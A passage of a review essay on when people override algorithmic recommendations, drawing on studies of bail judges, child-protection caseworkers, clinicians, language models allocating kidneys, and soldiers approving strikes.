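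### Language models that choose between patients

In most of these experiments, researchers decided what the machine would recommend. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) instead let language models choose what to recommend. They gave the models simplified cases in which two patients need the same kidney. Other researchers had already put these cases to people.

In the first set of 14 cases, patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Most people favoured the younger patient, the lighter drinker and the patient with more dependants. The models generally matched them on age and drinking but not on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependants when nothing else differed, but did not match most people's choices when age or drinking also differed.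 Unlike the risk score in the sole carer's case, these models had information about dependants, but they did not use it as most people would.

The models also tended to base their choice on one characteristic. In a second set of cases, people usually gave age more weight than drinking, but they might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. The models and people nearly always agreed when one patient was better on every count, but in cases designed to divide opinion, most models often chose the patient whom most people would have turned down. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited.

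People's answers also varied much more than each model's repeated answers. Across the 14 cases, 17.3% of human choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of choices for each model. When Dickerson and colleagues offered the option of flipping a coin, people chose it fairly often and the models rarely did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

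Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing many people with one model answering many times, even though a single person might also be consistent. They argue that a hospital would use one system repeatedly, so every patient would face the same pattern of choices. Supporters of deference could see that as an advantage, because a patient's chances would no longer depend on which doctor was on duty. But a model can apply a bad rule consistently, and no hospital or public body chose the rules these models followed. A firm recommendation also gives the doctor no sign that reasonable people would disagree about the case. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

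Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The most accurate, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58% of people's choices to 77%, about as well as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The models also began to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had wanted to flip. A hospital that relied on such a model to send difficult choices to an ethics committee would refer many cases that people found clear and miss most of those they hesitated over.

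## What court data show about judges who depart from recommendations

In a written dilemma, the researcher can state what each option will lead to. Court records describe real decisions, but they never show what would have happened if the judge had chosen differently. In August 2018, a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug and gun charges. The man could not pay and, as McKay recounts, spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody knows whether he would have come to court if the judge had released him.

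This gap makes judges hard to compare. Suppose one judge releases 50 of 100 defendants and 5 of them (10%) miss court, while another releases 90 of 100 similar defendants and 18 of them (20%) miss court. The second judge may be worse at predicting who will turn up, or may have released the kind of riskier defendants the first judge jailed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judges' decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

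### Kentucky's recommendation against money bail

Researchers can more easily study whether recommendations change decisions, because they don't need data on outcomes. Kentucky's risk tool had twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. A court officer phoned the judge within a day of the defendant's booking and could mention the risk level but not the score. The June 2011 law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

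The legislature's cut-off was far more lenient than the judges' earlier practice. About 90% of cases scored below it, but judges had been setting no money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching that practice would have covered only scores below 4.

Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received no money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants. Judges still departed from the recommendation in roughly half the cases where it applied.

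The estimate of 30–40% for marginal cases comes from defendants close to the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is about as risky as one with 14, but under the law only the first received the recommendation. Before the law, defendants just below the cut-off were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the judge heard their risk described as "moderate" instead of "high". Afterwards the difference was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points measures the recommendation's effect if nothing else changed at the cut-off.

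The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases, and allowing for the remainder puts the effect of the recommendation at 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Among defendants with a risk score of 14, 16% avoided money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30–40%, or about five more lenient decisions per hundred marginal cases.

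The recommendation seems to have done more than inform judges, because it changed decisions even when they already knew the risk level. Albright's clearest check uses people charged with misdemeanours who scored zero. Judges hardly needed a tool to see that these defendants were low risk, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright's explanation is that a judge takes less of the blame for a release that goes wrong when the legislature recommended it. This is the same incentive as the deviation cost in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, but here it favours leniency.

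The evidence that new information did not change judges' decisions is stronger than the evidence that concern about blame did. Some judges may have changed their decisions out of respect for the legislature, which is entitled to set bail policy. Others may have wanted to avoid the small effort of giving a reason for departing from the recommendation. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with a change in the consequences of mistakes.

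Elections provide a more direct test of public pressure. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Respect for the law or the algorithm probably doesn't change with the electoral calendar, so fear of criticism is a more plausible explanation. Pretrial misconduct changed little, which suggests that the additional detentions did little for public safety.

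### Who benefited from the Kentucky recommendation

Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores avoided money bail at similar rates. A 2024 version of Albright's paper found that the recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants ended up 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had followed every recommendation, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average.

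Across Kentucky as a whole, judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports. But when Albright compared defendants who appeared before the same judges, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. The statewide difference therefore does not mean that the typical judge treated the two groups differently.

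Most of the racial difference arose between judges, so an official who reviewed judges one at a time for unequal treatment could have missed most of it. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful the share was above 30%. Where the share was 10 points higher, judges' response to the recommendation was about 4 points smaller. Albright suggests that the recommendation may have given judges less political cover in racially mixed places. Those judges may also have differed in other ways that the data do not capture.

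### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

Albright's study shows that recommendations influence judges, but it does not show whether judges are right to depart from them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) examined that question in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using bail records from a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States.

Their method first removes differences in leniency by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 70%, the algorithm releases the 70% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but releases more of them than it recommends, will therefore do as well as the algorithm. A judge does worse only by releasing riskier people in place of safer ones.

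The judge will have jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers estimate those outcomes from other judges' decisions. The court assigned cases almost at random, so all the judges saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released more of them than others. Suppose that when judges release 80% of the low-scoring group, 14% of those released miss court or are rearrested, and that when judges release 90%, 16% do. Extending that trend to 100% gives an estimate that 18% would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the whole group.

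The last step is to repeat this calculation for many cut-offs and compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's release rate, allowing for chance. If 20% of the people a judge released got into trouble, compared with 18% under the algorithm, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness. In the 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues report that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges overrode the algorithm no more accurately than if they had chosen at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new crimes, and when they extended the line in other ways.

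The argument for deference depends on people being unable to tell when they are right to disagree with a system. That seems true of most of these judges, but not all. A court could in principle let the best judges override freely and restrict the rest. It would need each judge's record to tell them apart, because the two groups had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience. The one notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

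Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the data. The better judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which only weakly predicts risk. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on pretrial release. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. These explanations are tentative. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the study included only 62 judges, so the best 10% are about six people.

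Using another method, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is consistent with the 90% figure because it is a minimum and comes from a different court. A judge can also do slightly worse than an algorithm without making mistakes consistent enough for researchers to identify.

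### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, dealt with the missing outcomes by randomizing whether officials saw the recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, officials called commissioners saw the PSA results in a random half of first hearings. The results included a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial.

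Randomization makes the two groups similar, so about the same number of people in each would stay out of trouble if released. Suppose that number is 700 in every 1,000. If commissioners give signature bonds to 600 of those 700 without the PSA and 580 with it, they must have imposed needless cash bail on 100 people without the PSA and 120 with it. The researchers can calculate that the PSA led to 20 more needless bail decisions per 1,000 people, even though they can't identify the people involved.

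The trial also reveals how often commissioners agreed with a recommendation they had never seen. The following percentages come from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report:

| Commissioner's decision | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Commissioners made the recommended decision in about three-quarters of cases when they saw the PSA (last column) and in 70% of cases when they didn't, so the PSA changed the overall rate of agreement by less than six points. The first figure alone would therefore overstate how much they deferred to it. Most departures were more lenient than recommended, whereas in Kentucky they could only be harsher, because the law recommended only leniency. Whether overrides tend to be harsh or lenient depends partly on where officials set the threshold.

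Showing commissioners the PSA did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the earlier analysis of this trial, found hints that showing the PSA spared women needlessly harsh decisions. But the 2025 analysis found no significant change in errors for either sex. Following the PSA every time would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioners imposed.

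Whether that makes the PSA worse overall depends on how bad needless bail is. When the outcome is new crime, the data clearly favour the commissioners only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio the comparison is inconclusive, and the data did not clearly favour the PSA at any ratio that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested.

Their analysis covers about 40% of the trial's cases. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45% received signature bonds when commissioners saw the PSA, compared with 58% when they did not. But the rate of new crime across all cases was almost the same, 28% with the PSA and 27% without. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness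 did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. The second explanation raises a question about what counts as a correct decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat cash bail as correct if the defendant would have committed a crime after receiving a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented that crime.

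The algorithm beat most judges in one place but did no better than commissioners in another, partly because the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. The Wisconsin researchers tested recommendations at the threshold local officials had chosen, which was stricter than the commissioners' usual practice. An algorithm can recommend too much bail if its threshold is too strict, even when it ranks defendants better than a person does.

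### A judge with more than one aim

These comparisons score judges on missed court dates and crime, so a judge who also has other aims can score badly without misjudging anyone's risk. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues discussed this omitted payoff problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. Albright reports their finding that letting an algorithm decide could cut the jail population by 42% with no change in crime. But they recognised that other aims might explain some of the judges' apparent mistakes.

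The sole carer's case shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge sees four defendants, estimates every risk correctly and releases two. At the same release rate, the algorithm releases the two with the lowest risk.

| Defendant | Risk | Algorithm | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | Release | Release |
| B | 30% | Release | Detain |
| C, a sole carer | 40% | Detain | Release |
| D | 50% | Detain | Detain |

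The average risk among those released is 25% for the algorithm and 30% for the judge, so the judge appears to be the worse predictor. But under the earlier weights of 1 for a needless detention, 3 for a harmful release and 1 for the harm to the child, the total expected harm is 3.6 for the algorithm's choices and 3.0 for the judge's. Matching the release rates does not solve this problem, because it accounts for a judge who is more lenient with everyone but not for one who is more lenient with parents.

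Kleinberg and colleagues checked other aims that judges might have. They found that an algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities, so concern for either could not explain the judges' choices. This approach works only for aims that researchers can measure, and the data may not record whether a defendant has a child at home.

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law let judges consider a fact about a defendant only if it was relevant to the risk of misconduct, so scoring them on misconduct was a fair test of the job the law gave them. A judge who released defendant C purely for the child's sake would have gone beyond that job. The study would have counted the release against the judge's accuracy, but it can't show whether the release was morally right.

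Angelova and colleagues looked for signs that judges were pursuing aims the law excluded. Their results were similar within groups defined by race, age, education and severity of the charge, so leniency towards one of those groups is unlikely to explain them. But sole carers can belong to any of these groups, so the check does not rule out leniency towards them. The weaker judges' behaviour is better evidence that many overrides were plain mistakes. Some of the 90% may have been merciful, but mercy does not explain jailing a low-risk person because someone else committed a violent crime, which does nothing for the rights or welfare of the person jailed, or of a child.

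Other aims can also improve a judge's score. A judge might refuse to set money bail for poor defendants because he or she thinks it is unjust to jail people for being poor. If many of those defendants were low risk, the judge would seem good at predicting risk, even though the decisions were based on a view about justice.

Judges have more freedom to pursue other aims at sentencing, because a sentence can reflect blame as well as future risk. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Risk scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend.

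Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less blameworthy, but this leniency is a mistake on a measure that counts only reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' prediction errors by overlooking such conflicts between aims. Even if a score predicted young people's reoffending perfectly, a judge could accept the prediction and still think a long sentence undeserved.

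Their study also gives a reason for caution about judges' discretion, because Albright cites it as evidence that judges may be more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who have the same score. Leniency towards white defendants looks the same in sentencing records as leniency towards the young, since in both cases one group receives lighter sentences than its scores would suggest. Only leniency towards the young has a recognised justification in sentencing law.

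## What caseworkers and clinicians say when they disagree with a recommendation

Sentencing records show that judges in Virginia were lenient with young defendants, but researchers have to infer why. Child protection workers in Douglas County, Colorado, let researchers film them while they decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings about 207 reports. The transcripts record the workers' objections to a risk score as they raised them.

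### Two changed decisions

The county's tool rates a child's risk of removal from 1 to 20, using 460 predictors from child welfare and public benefits records but nothing from the new report that the team is discussing. The county randomly decided which teams could see the score. Those teams first discussed the family's history and the new report, reached a view, and then opened the score. Kempt and Nagel recommend the same order for doctors.

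When the score matched their view, workers said that it "makes sense" and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning such a score. Middling scores frustrated the teams. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another called such scores useless. The screen showed the percentage chance of removal at each score. A team could have set a threshold and investigated every child above it, but no team discussed the percentages.

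Workers usually explained away a score that clashed with their view. One guessed that a score would be 8, learned that it was 15, and decided to "stick with 8". Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed after a high score. In one, a team was about to close a report of physical abuse, saw a score of 16, and looked again at cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed combining the two. Some of the 207 reports went to teams without the score, so the two changes are out of fewer than 207 relevant cases.

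Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant link between scores and decisions, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out that a ten-point rise in the score could increase the odds of an investigation by more than half. The meetings took place in one county, soon after the county introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were watching.

### Factual and ethical objections

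The workers complained that the tool relied too much on old data, gave certain risk factors too much or too little weight, and lacked context. Most of the examples are factual objections, which someone could make even if they shared every value built into the tool. In one case, workers thought a score was too high because it counted allegations against a biological parent, when the child was spending nights with a new step-parent. They thought another score was too low because a recent divorce seemed to have set off a parent's drinking, which old records could not show.

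Other objections are harder to classify. One team closed a report that had a score of 19 because the concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. The team may have been making the factual point that old concerns are weak evidence of present danger, or the ethical point that it is unfair to investigate parents again for something the agency had already dealt with.

The clearest value judgement came in a report of neglect that also scored 19. A worker pointed out that the child wasn't malnourished, had soap, "even if it's small pieces", and had made it home from school. The worker was using these facts to judge how bad parenting must be before the state steps in. Teams made a similar judgement about alcohol, deciding that a parent's regular drinking did not justify an investigation but that driving a child while drunk did. Workers also defended four decisions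 to close a report by noting that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had been referred to a counsellor. The tool predicts removal and doesn't estimate how much another investigation would help, so the workers were weighing something it leaves out, though their concern was as much practical as ethical.

None of the remarks that Eiermann and colleagues quote mentions the distress an investigation can cause, which is the main ethical reason not to open one. Workers may have taken it for granted, or found it easier to criticise the data. The paper groups remarks by theme and doesn't count how many raised ethical concerns, so it can't show how often those concerns decided a case.

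Some of the factual objections were probably mistaken. Workers often assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but this tool did not use those records. One worker thought a score was low because the family's history contained only a drink-driving charge, which the tool had probably never counted. The worker could still have been right that the child was in danger.

### Whether discretion protected children

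Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), in *Algorithms and Decision-making*, report the randomised trial from which the transcripts came. According to Eiermann and colleagues, workers with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. That fits the two changed decisions, both of which were more cautious than the original plan. The trial could not establish whether children were safer, partly because the pandemic disrupted it. A family reported more than once could also move between the groups with and without scores.

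Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills avoided that second problem in *Better Together?*, their trial of 4,681 children in another Colorado county, by keeping each household in the same group for 17 months. Teams of about five workers could consult a similar score for a random half of families, and they recorded the score in at least 73% of those cases. The researchers measured harm using hospital records, which did not depend on the agency's decisions.

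Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% when teams had access to the score, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. That result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An August 2025 version of *Better Together?* reported a 29% fall. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing different children to visit, for reasons other than the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and high-scoring children were no more likely to receive a visit. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not. Among children whose reports the teams closed, later harm was somewhat lower with the score, which suggests that teams had become better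 at recognising who was safe.

Scores in Douglas County may still have influenced workers even though they were not linked to decisions. Grimon and Mills also found almost no link, in a trial where access to scores improved children's outcomes. The teams' notes from that trial suggest how this could happen. When the score was available, workers mentioned custody or other children in the family more often, and used more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". This fits Grimon and Mills's explanation that the score left workers more time to think. If so, the tool's reliance on old records, which the Douglas County workers complained about, was useful to people who understood it and looked elsewhere for other information.

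The evidence on race is weaker. Without the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar risk, but with the score, the rates were about the same. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, however, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank, though by amounts that chance could explain.

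*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a newer trial that found a different pattern. It covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Fewer reports may mean less maltreatment, but foster care could also reduce reports by separating children from the people who used to make them.

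All three trials compared people who had a score with people who did not, and both groups were free to decide. The trials therefore measure the effect of giving a score to people who use their own judgment, but they cannot directly show how those people's decisions compare with following the score alone. Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide alone, partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the family's history. They estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, and were less likely to investigate Hispanic and low-income children disproportionately.

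### When the tool showed the wrong score

A fault in Allegheny County accidentally created a more direct test of discretion. After the county introduced its tool in August 2016, some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Riccardo Fogliato, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones.

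Workers did not simply follow the faulty scores. When the displayed score was too low, they investigated more often than in cases with the same true score and no error. Those investigations were more likely to lead to services for the family or to reopen an earlier case, which suggests the workers had recognised a real danger. Workers may have shown some automation bias when the tool wrongly marked a report for mandatory investigation. They investigated these reports more often, and fewer of the investigations led to further action, but there were only 41 such reports.

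The fault did not affect families at random, so the affected families may have differed in ways that workers could see. Most errors were also small, and workers could still look up the correct records, which many had learned to interpret before the tool existed. Newer staff might have done worse. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline workers, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had started before the tool.

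Fogliato and colleagues also calculated which reports the Allegheny tool would have selected if it had made the same number of decisions to investigate on its own:

| Who decides | Reports involving a Black child investigated | Other reports investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone (calculated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

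Workers' discretion therefore kept the racial gap smaller than the tool alone would have made it, but no smaller than it was before the county adopted the tool. Among reports with the same score and kind of allegation, workers were also more likely to investigate those involving a Black child. Someone who cares most about the overall gap would prefer the workers' decisions, while someone who thinks equal scores deserve equal treatment might prefer the tool's. Grimon and Mills cite two other studies of the Allegheny tool that found racial disparities fell after its adoption, so researchers disagree about whether it narrowed the gap.

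### Intensive-care doctors thinking aloud

Child protection teams can usually wait until the next morning to discuss a report. Doctors treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, have less time and often no clearly correct treatment. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues asked 25 doctors training as intensive-care specialists to think aloud while planning treatment for four difficult cases. In three of the cases, each doctor saw AI information such as a risk estimate, a suggested treatment or a summary of how other clinicians had treated similar patients.

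The doctors often rejected the AI's suggestions, and sometimes this helped them think. For one patient, the AI favoured giving neither fluids nor drugs to raise blood pressure. One doctor disagreed, and only then looked for facts about the patient that would justify the drugs. The doctor noticed signs of a kidney complication of liver disease and became more confident in giving the drugs.

Learning what colleagues had done could have the opposite effect. One doctor planned to stop fluids and give diuretics, which remove excess fluid, until the screen showed that "pretty much nobody did that". The doctor then looked for another way to deal with the fluid. Colleagues may know something useful about such patients, but going against their choices can also make a doctor feel exposed, and a change of plan alone doesn't show which reason was behind it.

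The AI can influence doctors even when they override it. For another patient, the AI highlighted a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw this warning checked further, found that the disease had resolved, and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave this patient more than a litre. Counting only agreement with the AI would miss that its warning had prompted the bolder treatment.

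Ethical reasons came up mainly as disagreements about what to aim for. One doctor thought the risk of death was the right thing to predict, because nothing else matters if the patient dies. Another thought more about getting patients off blood pressure drugs. A clinician in a neurological unit, interviewed separately, said that protecting the brain could take priority over the blood pressure targets in sepsis guidelines. Patients' wishes were less likely to come up, because the researchers excluded records made after a patient moved to comfort care alone.

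### Gut feeling and reassurance in cardiology

Patients' wishes were more prominent in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 11 Dutch heart specialists and 20 patients. The interviews, from 2020 and 2021, were about a system that uses health records to identify people who probably do not have coronary artery disease and can avoid a scan. Nobody in the study had used the system in practice, so the answers describe what people expected to do.

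Seven specialists and half the patients worried that a low-risk result would not reassure people with symptoms, who would want the scan anyway. Four specialists said they should accommodate a patient's needs or fears, even if that meant extra tests. One of them said they would first ask whether the patient truly believed the scan would help. Ordering a scan for this reason is an ethical override, because the doctor can accept that disease is unlikely and still want to give the patient peace of mind.

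Two specialists and three patients thought doctors should be able to overrule the system on intuition. One specialist said they would always do so if they had a "gut feeling" that something was wrong. Here the doctor disagrees with the system about the facts, because they suspect the patient is ill. A doctor might also overrule the system and order the same scan to reassure a patient, and a frightened patient could easily prompt both kinds of override. A standard list of override reasons would have to include them as separate entries.

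Ten of the eleven specialists thought the doctor should remain fully responsible for the decision. One made an exception for strict rules that tied treatment to a score, because a doctor in such a "straitjacket" would have no real choice. That view makes responsibility depend on the freedom to overrule the score, but it doesn't show that doctors will use that freedom well.

Drogt and colleagues warn that people may trust a system only when it confirms what they already believe. They point out that intuitions about heart disease can be biased, and doctors have often thought of it as a male condition. One woman in the study said she had received about five diagnoses and spent three separate weeks in the hospital without learning what was wrong. If the system had flagged a risk that her doctors dismissed on intuition, overruling the system would have repeated their mistake.

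### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

The Douglas County workers had formed a view before they opened the score, so their criticisms of the score can at most explain why they kept that view. Workers who thought the tool relied too heavily on old records also had reason to doubt the scores that agreed with them, since those came from the same records, but they raised the problem only when a score disagreed. This suggests that they often disagreed first and found a reason afterward, although a surprising score can also lead people to notice a real flaw.

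People may also fail to notice that an AI influenced them. Some of the intensive-care doctors agreed with the AI but denied that it had influenced their decision. They may have been right, but a comparison between doctors suggests an effect that individuals could easily miss. For one patient, every version of the AI display mentioned diuretics in some way. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered giving them, compared with one of the six who saw none, and nine of the twelve gave them. A doctor who gave diuretics could honestly cite the patient's worsening breathing without realising that the display had brought the option to mind. With only six doctors in the comparison group, chance could account for some of the difference.

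A worker speaking to colleagues, or a doctor who may have to defend a decision later, also has reason to choose an explanation that others will accept. In one Douglas County meeting, workers worried that a supervisor might reverse their decision to close a report "because of the score". A complaint about missing data is easier to defend to a supervisor than a feeling that the family has suffered enough.

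Even when clinicians give their real reason for an override, that reason may be a poor guide to whether the override was right. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 images, first alone and then three months later with an AI's answers. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33, or about a third.

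The published counts imply that the AI was right in 64 to 69 of the 104 readings where clinicians rejected it, so following it every time would have roughly doubled the number of correct answers in those readings. More experienced clinicians did better but were still right less than half the time. Professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections and senior trainees in 14 of 30, compared with 8 of 48 for junior trainees. These clinicians could not reliably tell when they were right to disagree, which is what people who argue for deference assume.

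The test favoured the AI in some ways. Yi and colleagues used only images on which two specialists had agreed, and the clinicians saw a single still picture with no patient to examine or question. They typically spent about three seconds on each image. The three-month gap makes it uncertain whether clinicians who appeared to reject the AI's advice were really doing so. Clinicians changed 33 correct diagnoses to wrong ones even though the AI agreed with their first answer, so some readings evidently varied for reasons unrelated to its advice.

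Yi and colleagues did not ask the clinicians why they rejected the AI, and Eiermann and colleagues recorded reasons but did not follow what happened to the children. A study that recorded both reasons and outcomes could show whether people who cite outdated records, for example, are right more often than people who cite a gut feeling. It could not settle whether a cardiologist should scan a frightened patient whose heart is probably healthy. A clear scan would confirm the system's prediction, but the doctor may have ordered the scan without doubting that prediction.

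## Strike recommendations: experiments with soldiers and reports from war

An officer deciding whether to approve a military strike, like a cardiologist deciding whether to order a scan, has to judge both what the facts are and what they justify. An unnecessary scan to calm a frightened patient does little harm, but an officer's mistake in either judgment can kill people.

### What a commander has to judge

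International humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, sets separate requirements for an attack. The commander must first establish that the target is lawful, such as an enemy fighter or an ammunition store. This rule is a constraint, because the law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever they would achieve. The commander must then take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, for example by waiting until a street is empty or choosing a smaller weapon. If the attack would probably still harm civilians, the commander must weigh that harm against the concrete and direct military advantage and decide whether the harm would be excessive, a test lawyers call proportionality.

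Suppose a system reports a 90% chance that a man in a house is an enemy commander, estimates that a strike would kill four civilians, and recommends the strike. The two figures are predictions. The recommendation also implies that four deaths would not be excessive. The law has no formula for deciding that, and the legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. One officer might reject the recommendation because a patrol has just seen the man leave. Another might accept both figures and still think that killing this man does not justify four civilian deaths.

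Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, worries that software makes the judgement about acceptable civilian harm look like arithmetic. An officer who sees an estimate of 4 civilian deaths beside a target, and knows that headquarters usually allows 5, may consider nothing else. The estimate does not include families who would lose their homes or a clinic that would lose its water supply. Dorsey stresses that the duty to take precautions comes first, so the officer should ask how to avoid the four deaths before asking whether they are acceptable.

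Software may already have influenced earlier choices by the time an officer reviews a strike. US doctrine published in 2018 describes a targeting cycle of setting objectives, finding and ranking targets, comparing weapons, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Armed forces reportedly use AI in several of these phases. An officer can reject a target on the list but has no easy way to notice a less harmful one that was left off.

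### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested how soldiers respond to such recommendations in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026). They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they planned to have participants assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts.

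According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially when the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information closed this gap, but the abstract of the researchers' paper, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports only that explanations reduced the aversion to the system.

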